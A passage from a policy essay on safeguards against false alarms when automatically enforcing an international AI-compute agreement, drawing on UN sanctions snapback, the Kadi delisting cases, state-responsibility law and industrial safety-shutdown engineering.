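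The UN's list of people and groups associated with Al-Qaida and Islamic State has a much lower standard of proof. Governments must freeze a listed person's assets and stop them from travelling. The UN Security Council (2023) guidelines for the list do not require a criminal charge or conviction, because the measures are meant to prevent terrorism rather than punish it. If someone challenges a listing, the reviewer considers whether there is enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible basis" for it.

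| Standard | Who applies it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully conclusive" evidence | International Court of Justice | A judgment that a state committed genocide |
| "Reasonable grounds to believe" | OPCW investigators | A report naming those responsible |
| "Reasonable and credible basis" | Reviewer of the UN terrorism list | Keeping a person's assets frozen |

None of these standards is defined as a percentage, and they do not rise steadily with the harm a mistake would do, as the threshold F/(F + M) would. Having one's money frozen for years is worse than being named in a report, yet it requires no stronger proof. Freezes are usually defended as preventive and temporary. Supporters of automatic chip disablement could make the same argument, but it weakens the longer the measure lasts.

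### One complaint restores the sanctions

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* and the text of the deal attached to it set out a procedure, called snapback, for restoring the UN sanctions.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A party complains to a Joint Commission of all the parties | 15 days |
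| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both consider the complaint | 15 days |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's non-binding opinion | 5 days |
| If still dissatisfied, the party notifies the Security Council, which votes on keeping the sanctions lifted | 30 days |

If the Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, they would return at the end of the 30 days. A permanent member can normally use its veto to block sanctions, but here it could use the veto to restore them. If France voted against continuing the relief, the sanctions would return even if the other 14 members voted for it. The complaining party could stop the process by telling the Council before the deadline that the issue had been resolved. The returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had properly signed with Iran.

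A party could start the 30-day period by notifying the Council of conduct that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance", without any independent body's agreement. Under the same resolution, the IAEA was to report a concern about compliance if it had "reasonable grounds" for it. As written, the resolution therefore required more evidence for the inspectors to report a concern than for a government to restore sanctions.

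Snapback requires a government to judge that there has been a violation and decide to complain, so it is not automated enforcement. It would become automated enforcement if a monitor's alarm replaced the complaint.

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. That was five votes short of the nine required, so the resolution would have failed even without a veto. Russia and China then tried and failed to extend the deadline, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September GMT.

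The dispute was about whether the three European governments had the right to complain. Iran had openly exceeded the deal's limits after the United States withdrew in 2018. It had built up 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to IAEA figures in Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), while the deal allowed only 3.67%. The case therefore did not test how snapback would handle a false alarm.

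*UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) sets out both sides. Iran, Russia and China argue that the Europeans skipped the earlier steps. The Europeans had started the dispute process in 2020, but the Joint Commission never met to consider the complaint. The three countries also say that the Europeans could not rely on the deal because they had broken their promises to help trade with Iran. If the complaint was invalid, the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire.

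The Europeans reply that the resolution requires only a notification. Its operative paragraphs support them, but the attached deal says that the notification should describe the party's good-faith efforts to complete the earlier steps. When Iran began to exceed the deal's limits, the Europeans themselves argued that it had skipped those steps.

The resolution did not say who should decide whether a complaint was valid. In 2020, the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members said it no longer had the right to do so, and the sanctions stayed lifted. An AI agreement with an automatic penalty would need to name a body that could quickly rule whether the trigger was valid.

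Political disagreement could not stop the UN sanctions on Iran from returning in 2025, but it has weakened them since. The committee that administers them works by consensus, and in April 2026 China and Russia opposed updates to its sanctions list and rejected the candidates for its panel of experts, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reports that the dispute also caused the longest delay ever in appointing chairs for the Council's other committees. The IAEA's Board voted in September 2026 to refer Iran to the Council for non-compliance, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate.

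UN sanctions depend on governments to carry them out, so a government that considers them invalid can ignore them. A chip with a built-in lock would stop working whether or not its owner agreed that the lock should have been triggered. This would make the penalty more reliable against a violator, but a wrongly accused state would lose the protection it gets when other governments refuse to enforce sanctions.

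Snapback also made penalties easier to impose than to correct. If it wrongly put a company back on the Iran list, removing the company would require consensus in a committee that two of its members say no longer exists.

### Getting off a UN list

The UN terrorism list originally had no independent appeal. In October 2001, the Security Council committee in charge of it added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence against him. He could ask a government to take up his case, but any member of the committee could keep him on the list by objecting to his removal.

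Kadi challenged the freeze in the EU's courts. In 2008, the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him because he had no real chance to defend himself. It left the freeze in place for three months to give the EU time to correct the procedure before he could move his money. The EU then gave him a short summary of its reasons and renewed the freeze.

Kadi won a second time in 2010, and the European Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2013. It ruled that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons for a listing has a "sufficiently solid factual basis". The authorities have to supply the evidence, and the listed person does not have to disprove the accusation. In Kadi's case, the authorities had not backed up any of the allegations. Robodebt, by contrast, placed the burden of proof on benefit recipients. The court's rule would help a data centre's operator, who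 might find it impossible to prove that no secret training had ever taken place.

The EU court had no power over the UN list. In December 2009, after the first judgment and other criticism, the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, questions the listed person and recommends whether to remove the name. The Council's negotiators were never likely to accept a court, and Lang (2021), in *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law*, treats the office as a way of judging cases without one.

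At first, the committee needed consensus to remove anyone, but the Council reversed this default in 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, it now takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Council. A permanent member can still use its veto there. A United Nations (2012) report by a human-rights expert recommended further changes to make the process fully meet human-rights standards. Another weakness is that the Ombudsperson cannot force governments to reveal secret evidence.

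The Ombudsperson has four months to gather information, then two months to talk to the listed person and write a report, and can extend each stage by two months. Including the 60-day wait, a successful request usually takes between eight months and a little over a year. The UN removed Kadi from its list in October 2012 after such a review, 11 years after adding him.

By late September 2024, 102 cases had gone through the whole process, about seven a year. The committee granted 71 requests and denied 31, removing 66 people and 28 organisations (United Nations, 2024). Two notices, both titled *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, record further removals in February and June 2025.

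A 70% success rate does not mean that 70% of listings were mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply and many listed people never do. The Ombudsperson also considers whether the listing still has a basis, so someone who supported Al-Qaida but later left it can succeed. Kadi's court victories likewise show that the EU had too little evidence, not that the accusations were false.

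The same problem affects other legal findings. Courts rarely reopen their conclusions about facts, and much of the evidence in sanctions cases stays secret, so no one can calculate how often findings were factually wrong. Syria may offer an unusual chance to check some findings. Its new government gave the OPCW's investigators full access to the country and to original documents for the Kafr Zeita case. If they could use the same access to re-examine their four earlier reports, which they wrote without Syria's cooperation, they might learn how reliable their methods were.

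### When a state punishes by mistake

Where no treaty body can impose penalties, a government may take countermeasures against a state that has wronged it. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but are allowed to make the other state comply. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its *Articles on State Responsibility* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law.

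The other state must actually have broken the law. The commission's commentary says that a state relying on its own assessment "does so at its own risk", so an honest mistake is no defence. Suppose the United States disables the chips in a Chinese data centre because of the false alarm about a training run, and this breaches an American obligation to China. The United States is responsible even if its engineers were careful and the evidence gave a 95% probability of a violation. The decision could be illegal even if it was sensible given the harm each kind of error would cause.

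The United States would then have to restore the chips and pay for the damage. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, stopping 10,000 of them for a week would cost about $3.4 million. The owner could also claim any lost profits it could prove. Losing a week in a race with a rival developer would be very hard to put a price on.

Countermeasures also have limits when the violation is real. They must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, allow the state taking them to resume its own obligations afterwards. Temporarily slowing a chip could meet the second condition, but blowing its fuses would not if a slowdown would have worked. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken a treaty by abandoning its part of the project, but that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately by diverting most of the river's water.

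Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally ask the other state to comply, give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer if it urgently needs to protect its rights. An automated enforcer that acted within seconds would have to rely on this exception every time, even when the response could have waited a day.

These rules would protect the data centre only if the United States were obliged not to disable the centre's chips. If an American company declined to renew a licence and no agreement required the renewal, that might be unfriendly but legal. A treaty could also remove the protection by authorising automatic shutdowns after any alarm. A mistaken shutdown would then comply with the treaty, and China might have no claim to compensation. An agreement that allows automatic penalties should therefore give the innocent party a right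 to compensation even when no one has broken the agreement.

Holding states responsible for their mistakes would not necessarily prevent a cycle of retaliation. China could lawfully take countermeasures against a wrongful shutdown, but the United States, still believing the alarm was correct, would regard them as a second violation. International law requires countermeasures to stop once the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both sides. The United States and China would need to agree on such a tribunal beforehand.

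### Whether courts can act in time

One objection to relying on courts and appeals is that they are too slow. Bosnia filed its genocide case at the International Court of Justice in March 1993 and waited almost 14 years for the judgment. A forbidden training run might finish in weeks, and the developer could copy the resulting model long before a tribunal heard its first witness.

Interim measures, which protect the parties' rights until a court decides the case, are a partial answer. The International Court of Justice can order them before deciding who is right, if the rights claimed are plausible and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The court issued its first order in the Bosnian case after 19 days, telling Yugoslavia (later Serbia) to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. In 1999, it took about a day to order the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand,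 a German citizen.

Neither order prevented the harm. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day, and the Srebrenica massacre took place two years after the order to Yugoslavia. A tribunal that could send its order directly to the chips would not have to rely on governments to comply, but the chips would carry out a mistaken order just as reliably as a correct one.

In a dispute over a training run, both sides could claim irreparable harm. The accuser would fear a finished model that nobody could recall, and the accused would fear losing its lead. The harm from a short pause is probably easier to repair, because developers regularly save their progress during training and can resume from the last saved point. That argument would support a pause of a few days while someone examined the records, but not a shutdown lasting months.

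Interim relief can also protect the accused. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a tribunal can order a country to release a detained ship in return for a financial guarantee, without deciding whether the ship broke the law. Guinea seized the tanker *Saiga* in October 1997 and accused it of smuggling fuel. The tribunal ordered its release on 4 December, three weeks after receiving the application, in return for security that included $400,000. Guinea took almost three more months to comply. In 1999, the tribunal ruled the seizure illegal and awarded about $2.1 million in compensation.

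A financial guarantee works less well for chips than for a ship like the *Saiga*, which could do little harm while its owners and Guinea argued. A released data centre could finish the forbidden run, and a guilty government might gladly forfeit the money. The tribunal would have to attach conditions to the release, such as allowing the data centre to run only jobs that inspectors could observe.

Neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's general authority over disputes, and both can veto Security Council action to enforce its judgments. An AI agreement would therefore need its own tribunal, with judges available at short notice and technical staff who can interpret power-consumption records.

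## Safeguards for an automated enforcer, worked through one false alarm

A tribunal can't prevent a mistaken penalty that starts within a second of the alarm, even if its judges are on call. To see which safeguards could, suppose the wrongly reported data centre is in China and has 10,000 H100 chips, and that its power-management controller produces the rhythm the monitor mistakes for training. The times and costs below are invented unless a source is named.

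### When the alarm locks the chips

In the first version of the agreement, an alarm disables the chips directly and other penalties follow.

| Time after the alarm | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second | The enforcer locks all 10,000 chips |
| 1 hour | Engineers look for the cause, but the oscillation stopped when the chips did |
| 6 hours | Chip exports to China stop, because the agreement treats a lock as proof of a violation |
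| 1 day | China finds no training run, treats the lock as an attack and slows an American data centre |
| 1 day and 1 minute | The enforcer classifies this as a breach and locks a second Chinese site |
| 4 days | Engineers find the oscillation in the controller's old logs |
| 9 days | The governments agree to unlock the chips, but the export ban stays until a council votes to lift it |

At the earlier price of $2 an hour per chip, the first data centre loses $4.3 million worth of computing. The export ban and the retaliation probably do more damage, and neither required anyone to check the alarm. The lock also prevented engineers from collecting the best evidence of innocence. While the chips were running, an engineer could have changed the controller's settings and watched the suspicious line move in the power spectrum.

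### The same alarm in six steps

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that American lawmakers want AI kill switches but have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. A stepwise agreement would settle these questions before any accusation.

| Step | Evidence needed | Time limit | Reversible? | Appeal |
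|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One alarm | Answer within 24 hours | Yes | Request for more time |
| Independent confirmation | One alarm | 12 hours after the alarm | Yes | Objection to the method |
| Temporary limit | Two independent checks that agree | Expires after 72 hours, renewable until day 14 | Yes, except for lost work | On-call judge, within 24 hours |
| Inspection | The same two checks | Access within 24 hours | Not if inspectors see secrets | On-call judge |
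| Finding of non-compliance | Inspection report and a hearing | Day 14 | Yes, on new evidence | Full tribunal, within 30 days |
| Disablement | A finding upheld on appeal | Review every 90 days | Yes, if no fuses blow | Tribunal, on new evidence |

The false alarm would probably end at the confirmation step. The operator answers the query with job records, but the secretariat cannot yet trust them, so within 12 hours it also examines the network traffic between the chips. That traffic should not look like training, because the controller causes the power swings without the exchanges of results that training requires.

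With the error rates used earlier, a single alarm has a 3.5% chance of being true. A negative result from an independent second check lowers this to about 0.2%, and the secretariat can then close the case. Someone still has to repair the controller, or the alarm may return the next week.

The second check would miss about one false alarm in 100. The secretariat would then limit traffic between groups of chips. This would hamper training across thousands of chips much more than inference, which can often run on a few. Suppose the limit cuts training to 5% of normal speed and reduces the data centre's inference capacity by a fifth. Inspectors arrive a day later, adjust the controller and see the line move. If the limit lasts 48 hours in all, the operator loses about $192,000 of computing.

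Confirmation also keeps the number of inspections manageable. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If half of the example's 52 yearly false alarms came from China, inspecting all 26 would exceed that limit. Only two or three alarms a year, true or false, would pass both checks.

Several of these steps have a basis in published proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Six include challenge inspections, five include limits on chip-to-chip communication, and four include kill switches. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors access within 24 hours and let officials search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Their draft also lets the head of the treaty's technical body change a computing threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

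The *AI Kill Switch Act* likewise includes throttling as a milder alternative to a shutdown, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the session after the November 2026 elections.

Several parts of this procedure are inferences from the older cases: the order of the six steps, the 12-hour confirmation, the use of a traffic limit as a temporary response, the on-call judge, and the deadlines other than the 24 hours for access.

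### Spurious trips

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares proposed AI kill switches with the automatic shutdown systems already used in refineries and chemical plants. In these systems, sensors detect a hazard, a logic unit decides whether to act, and equipment such as valves stops the process.

*Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) distinguishes between a dangerous failure, in which such a system does not respond to a real hazard, and a spurious trip, in which it shuts the plant down when there is no hazard. Engineers calculate the rates of both, so they can easily see when a design reduces one by increasing the other. An AI agreement should set a maximum for each rate.

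However, the industry's vocabulary would be misleading in a treaty. Engineers class a spurious trip as a "safe failure", which makes sense if the plant is safe when it stops. Stopping a rival country's data centre may provoke retaliation, so a treaty body should treat a spurious trip as dangerous too.

Feldgoise and colleagues also recommend looking for the least disruptive measure that would halt an incident. Disconnecting one chip does far less collateral damage than cutting power to a whole data centre. For a suspected training run, limiting traffic between chips might be enough.

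### Two votes out of three

Safety engineers often use several channels and let them vote. Suppose the monitor has a power meter, a network tap and software that reads the chips' counters. Each has a 1% false-alarm probability and misses 5% of violations, and their errors are independent. If an alarm requires any two channels to agree, a false one occurs when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

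3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%

The same calculation with 5% gives a 0.7% chance of missing a violation.

| Rule | False-alarm probability | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 2% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |

The two-out-of-three rule is the only one in the table that improves on a single channel in both respects, but it would not justify an automatic lock. In the example with 52,000 tests and two violations a year, it would raise about 15 false alarms and two true ones, so about 11% of its alarms would be true.

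It would also fall far short of the strictest industrial standard. *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation* (2013) gives the limit for the most critical systems as less than one hazardous failure in 100 million hours. If a wrongful lock counted as a hazardous failure, that limit would allow about one every 11 years across 1,000 data centres.

### One fault in every channel

Voting works much less well if the channels can fail from a common cause. Engineers measure this with the beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures that also affect the other channels. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a method for nuclear control systems that estimates beta by scoring eight features of the design. Beta ranges from 0.001 for the best possible scores to 0.3 for the worst. The next table applies beta to false alarms and missed violations.

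| Beta | False-alarm probability | Missed violations | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 15 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 65 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 1.9% | 164 | 1% |

With a beta of 0.3, the monitor would raise more than ten times as many false alarms as its designers would expect if they assumed independence. Adding more channels with the same weakness would not help.

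Shared software is one possible common cause. In an example from *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis* (2020), all the processors that should shut down a nuclear reactor run the same program, so all of them could misjudge the pressure and respond too late. Using different designs helps, but according to *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), it never removes common causes completely.

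On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. The update made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed the computers. An automatic check before release had missed the fault. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. This took days in some organisations. A mistaken update to an enforcer's firmware could likewise lock chips around the world within minutes and take much longer to undo.

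CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once, and later promised to release such updates in stages. If an AI agreement sent new firmware to 1% of its 1,000 data centres first, a similar fault would stop ten of them. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could secretly delay an update until its rivals had installed it, and then be the only one able to break the new rules. Choosing the first sites at random from every country, and requiring the others to follow within days, would reduce this risk.

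The enforcer should also have a circuit breaker. The example produces about one false alarm a week, so five alarms in an hour would almost certainly have a common cause, such as a faulty update, sabotage or a coordinated violation. The system could then suspend every automatic penalty and call in a person. A saboteur might trigger the breaker deliberately, so queries and confirmation checks would have to continue during the suspension. Staged updates and the circuit breaker are inferences from the CrowdStrike failure.

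### When waiting lets a violator finish

Taking 12 hours to confirm a true alarm could be a serious mistake. Scher and colleagues' draft prohibits training runs that reach 10²⁴ operations. At half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would perform that many in about 56 hours, so they would complete 43% of them during a 24-hour wait for a reply.

The six steps allow 12 hours of training at full speed, then training at 5% speed until day 14. The slow period adds the equivalent of about 16 hours at full speed, for a total of about 28. After a finding, the data centre could run only inspector-observed jobs until the appeal ended. Whether a violator finishes its training run therefore depends on how many chips it has and how early the alarm comes.

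| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | The limit works if the alarm comes within |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 22 days |
| 10,000 | 56 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | Never |

For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the traffic limit would have to start at the first alarm, and weekly tests would be far too rare. With hourly tests and a 0.1% false-alarm probability, a compliant data centre would have about nine false alarms a year. If each triggered a 12-hour limit, the data centre would be restricted 1.2% of the time. That might be acceptable with compensation, though nearly all the limits would fall on innocent operators. Requiring approval before such a large cluster can start a training run would be safer than trying to detect the run after it starts.

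The result also depends on where the agreement sets its threshold. If it prohibited only runs above 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 chips would need 23 days to reach that threshold, and the six steps would leave plenty of time.

A temporary limit does not help if the model is already finished or if the training is in a data centre nobody knows about. It also may not stop an unfinished run from continuing elsewhere. A saved model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each is two terabytes, and a 10-gigabit connection could send it to another site in 27 minutes. A violator might also use training methods that need less communication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists advances in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

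The accused can also use appeals to stall. If it could keep postponing the hearing, it could finish a 56-hour training run in about 47 days at 5% speed. The agreement could prevent this by making each delay count against whoever caused it. If the accused missed a deadline without good reason, the data centre could run only observed jobs from day 14. If the treaty body was late, the limit would lapse, and the body could not impose another for the same signal without new evidence. Otherwise, an accuser could use repeated alarms to keep a rival's chips slow indefinitely.

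### Measuring and repairing errors

Other measures would show how often the enforcer was wrong or reduce the harm from its mistakes.

| Measure | Main weakness | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial operation without penalties | Violators can wait until it ends | Inference, close to Scher and colleagues' staged plan |
| Planted test cases | Analysts may recognise them | Inference from industrial testing |
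| Published error records | Details could help violators | Inference from the test-ban network |
| Preserved evidence | Job records contain secrets | Published proposal by Daley |
| Compensation | Money cannot restore a lost lead | Inference from the law of state responsibility |

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures before the full agreement. During that period, the enforcer could run without imposing penalties and record what it would have done. A year of weekly tests at 1,000 data centres would give 52,000 results. If investigators confirmed 15 false alarms, they could be fairly confident that the real rate was between about 0.016% and 0.05%. They would learn less about deception, because violators and saboteurs would have little reason to reveal their methods before penalties began.

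Planted tests are particularly useful for measuring missed violations. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) models shutdown systems that are needed no more than once a year. A fault could go unnoticed for months, so engineers test these systems periodically. A treaty body could similarly ask a cooperative operator to run a training job without telling the analysts. If the monitor detected 59 such jobs in a row, the body could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of jobs like them. Permitted jobs that resemble training would test for false alarms. The treaty body would have to disconnect the penalties first, and both governments should hold a sealed notice of each test so that nobody mistakes it for a real violation, as NORAD's simulated attack was mistaken for a real one.

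The same tests could check the shutdown mechanism. California's government has recommended that AI companies develop verified shutdown protocols for their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). For a treaty, the tests should also cover restarting, since a wrongly locked data centre would need to be restarted.

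Publishing the number and causes of errors each year, including those that staff caught in time, would probably let outsiders notice if the monitor gets worse, without revealing the thresholds or any site's power readings.

Storing the power readings would take only about 7 megabytes a day, at twenty readings a second and four bytes each. Job records are larger and more sensitive, so the operator could keep them and give both governments a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Daley's proposal for tamper-evident records has the same purpose. The monitoring body should also have to preserve evidence, because the operator may need the raw readings to find the error.

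Compensation would be affordable if few false alarms led to a penalty. With two independent checks, about one false alarm every two years would lead to a temporary limit, costing perhaps $200,000 each time. If all 52 yearly false alarms led to nine-day locks at data centres of this size, the bill would be about $225 million a year. Paying compensation from the monitoring body's budget would give its managers a reason to prevent errors, whereas Robodebt's managers counted false debts as successes. Payments should cover only documented losses, so that no operator could profit from provoking an alarm.

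### If the enforcer itself fails

The agreement also needs a rule for when one of the monitor's three channels fails. *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation* describes safety computers that exclude a failed unit and require the other two to agree. A monitor that did this would miss 9.75% of violations, compared with 0.7% with all three channels working. Accepting an alarm from either remaining channel would cut missed violations to 0.25% but raise the false-alarm probability from 0.03% to 2%. It would make sense to let either channel start a query, since people can still catch a false alarm at that stage, and to require both to agree before imposing a limit.

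Scher and colleagues, and Aarne and Petrie, propose defaults that would stop or restrict the chips if the whole monitor fails. These defaults prevent a violator from escaping the limits by sabotaging the monitor. But compliant data centres could also be shut down if a hostile third party disabled the monitor or its budget went unpaid.

A better default would depend on how much forbidden training a data centre could do unobserved. In a 24-hour outage, 10,000 H100s at half speed could not complete a prohibited run from scratch, so they could keep working while engineers repaired the monitor. In the same time, 100,000 chips could reach four times the prohibited level, so the traffic limit would have to start within an hour or two. The operator should receive compensation for the limit, and nobody should be able to use the limit as evidence of a violation.
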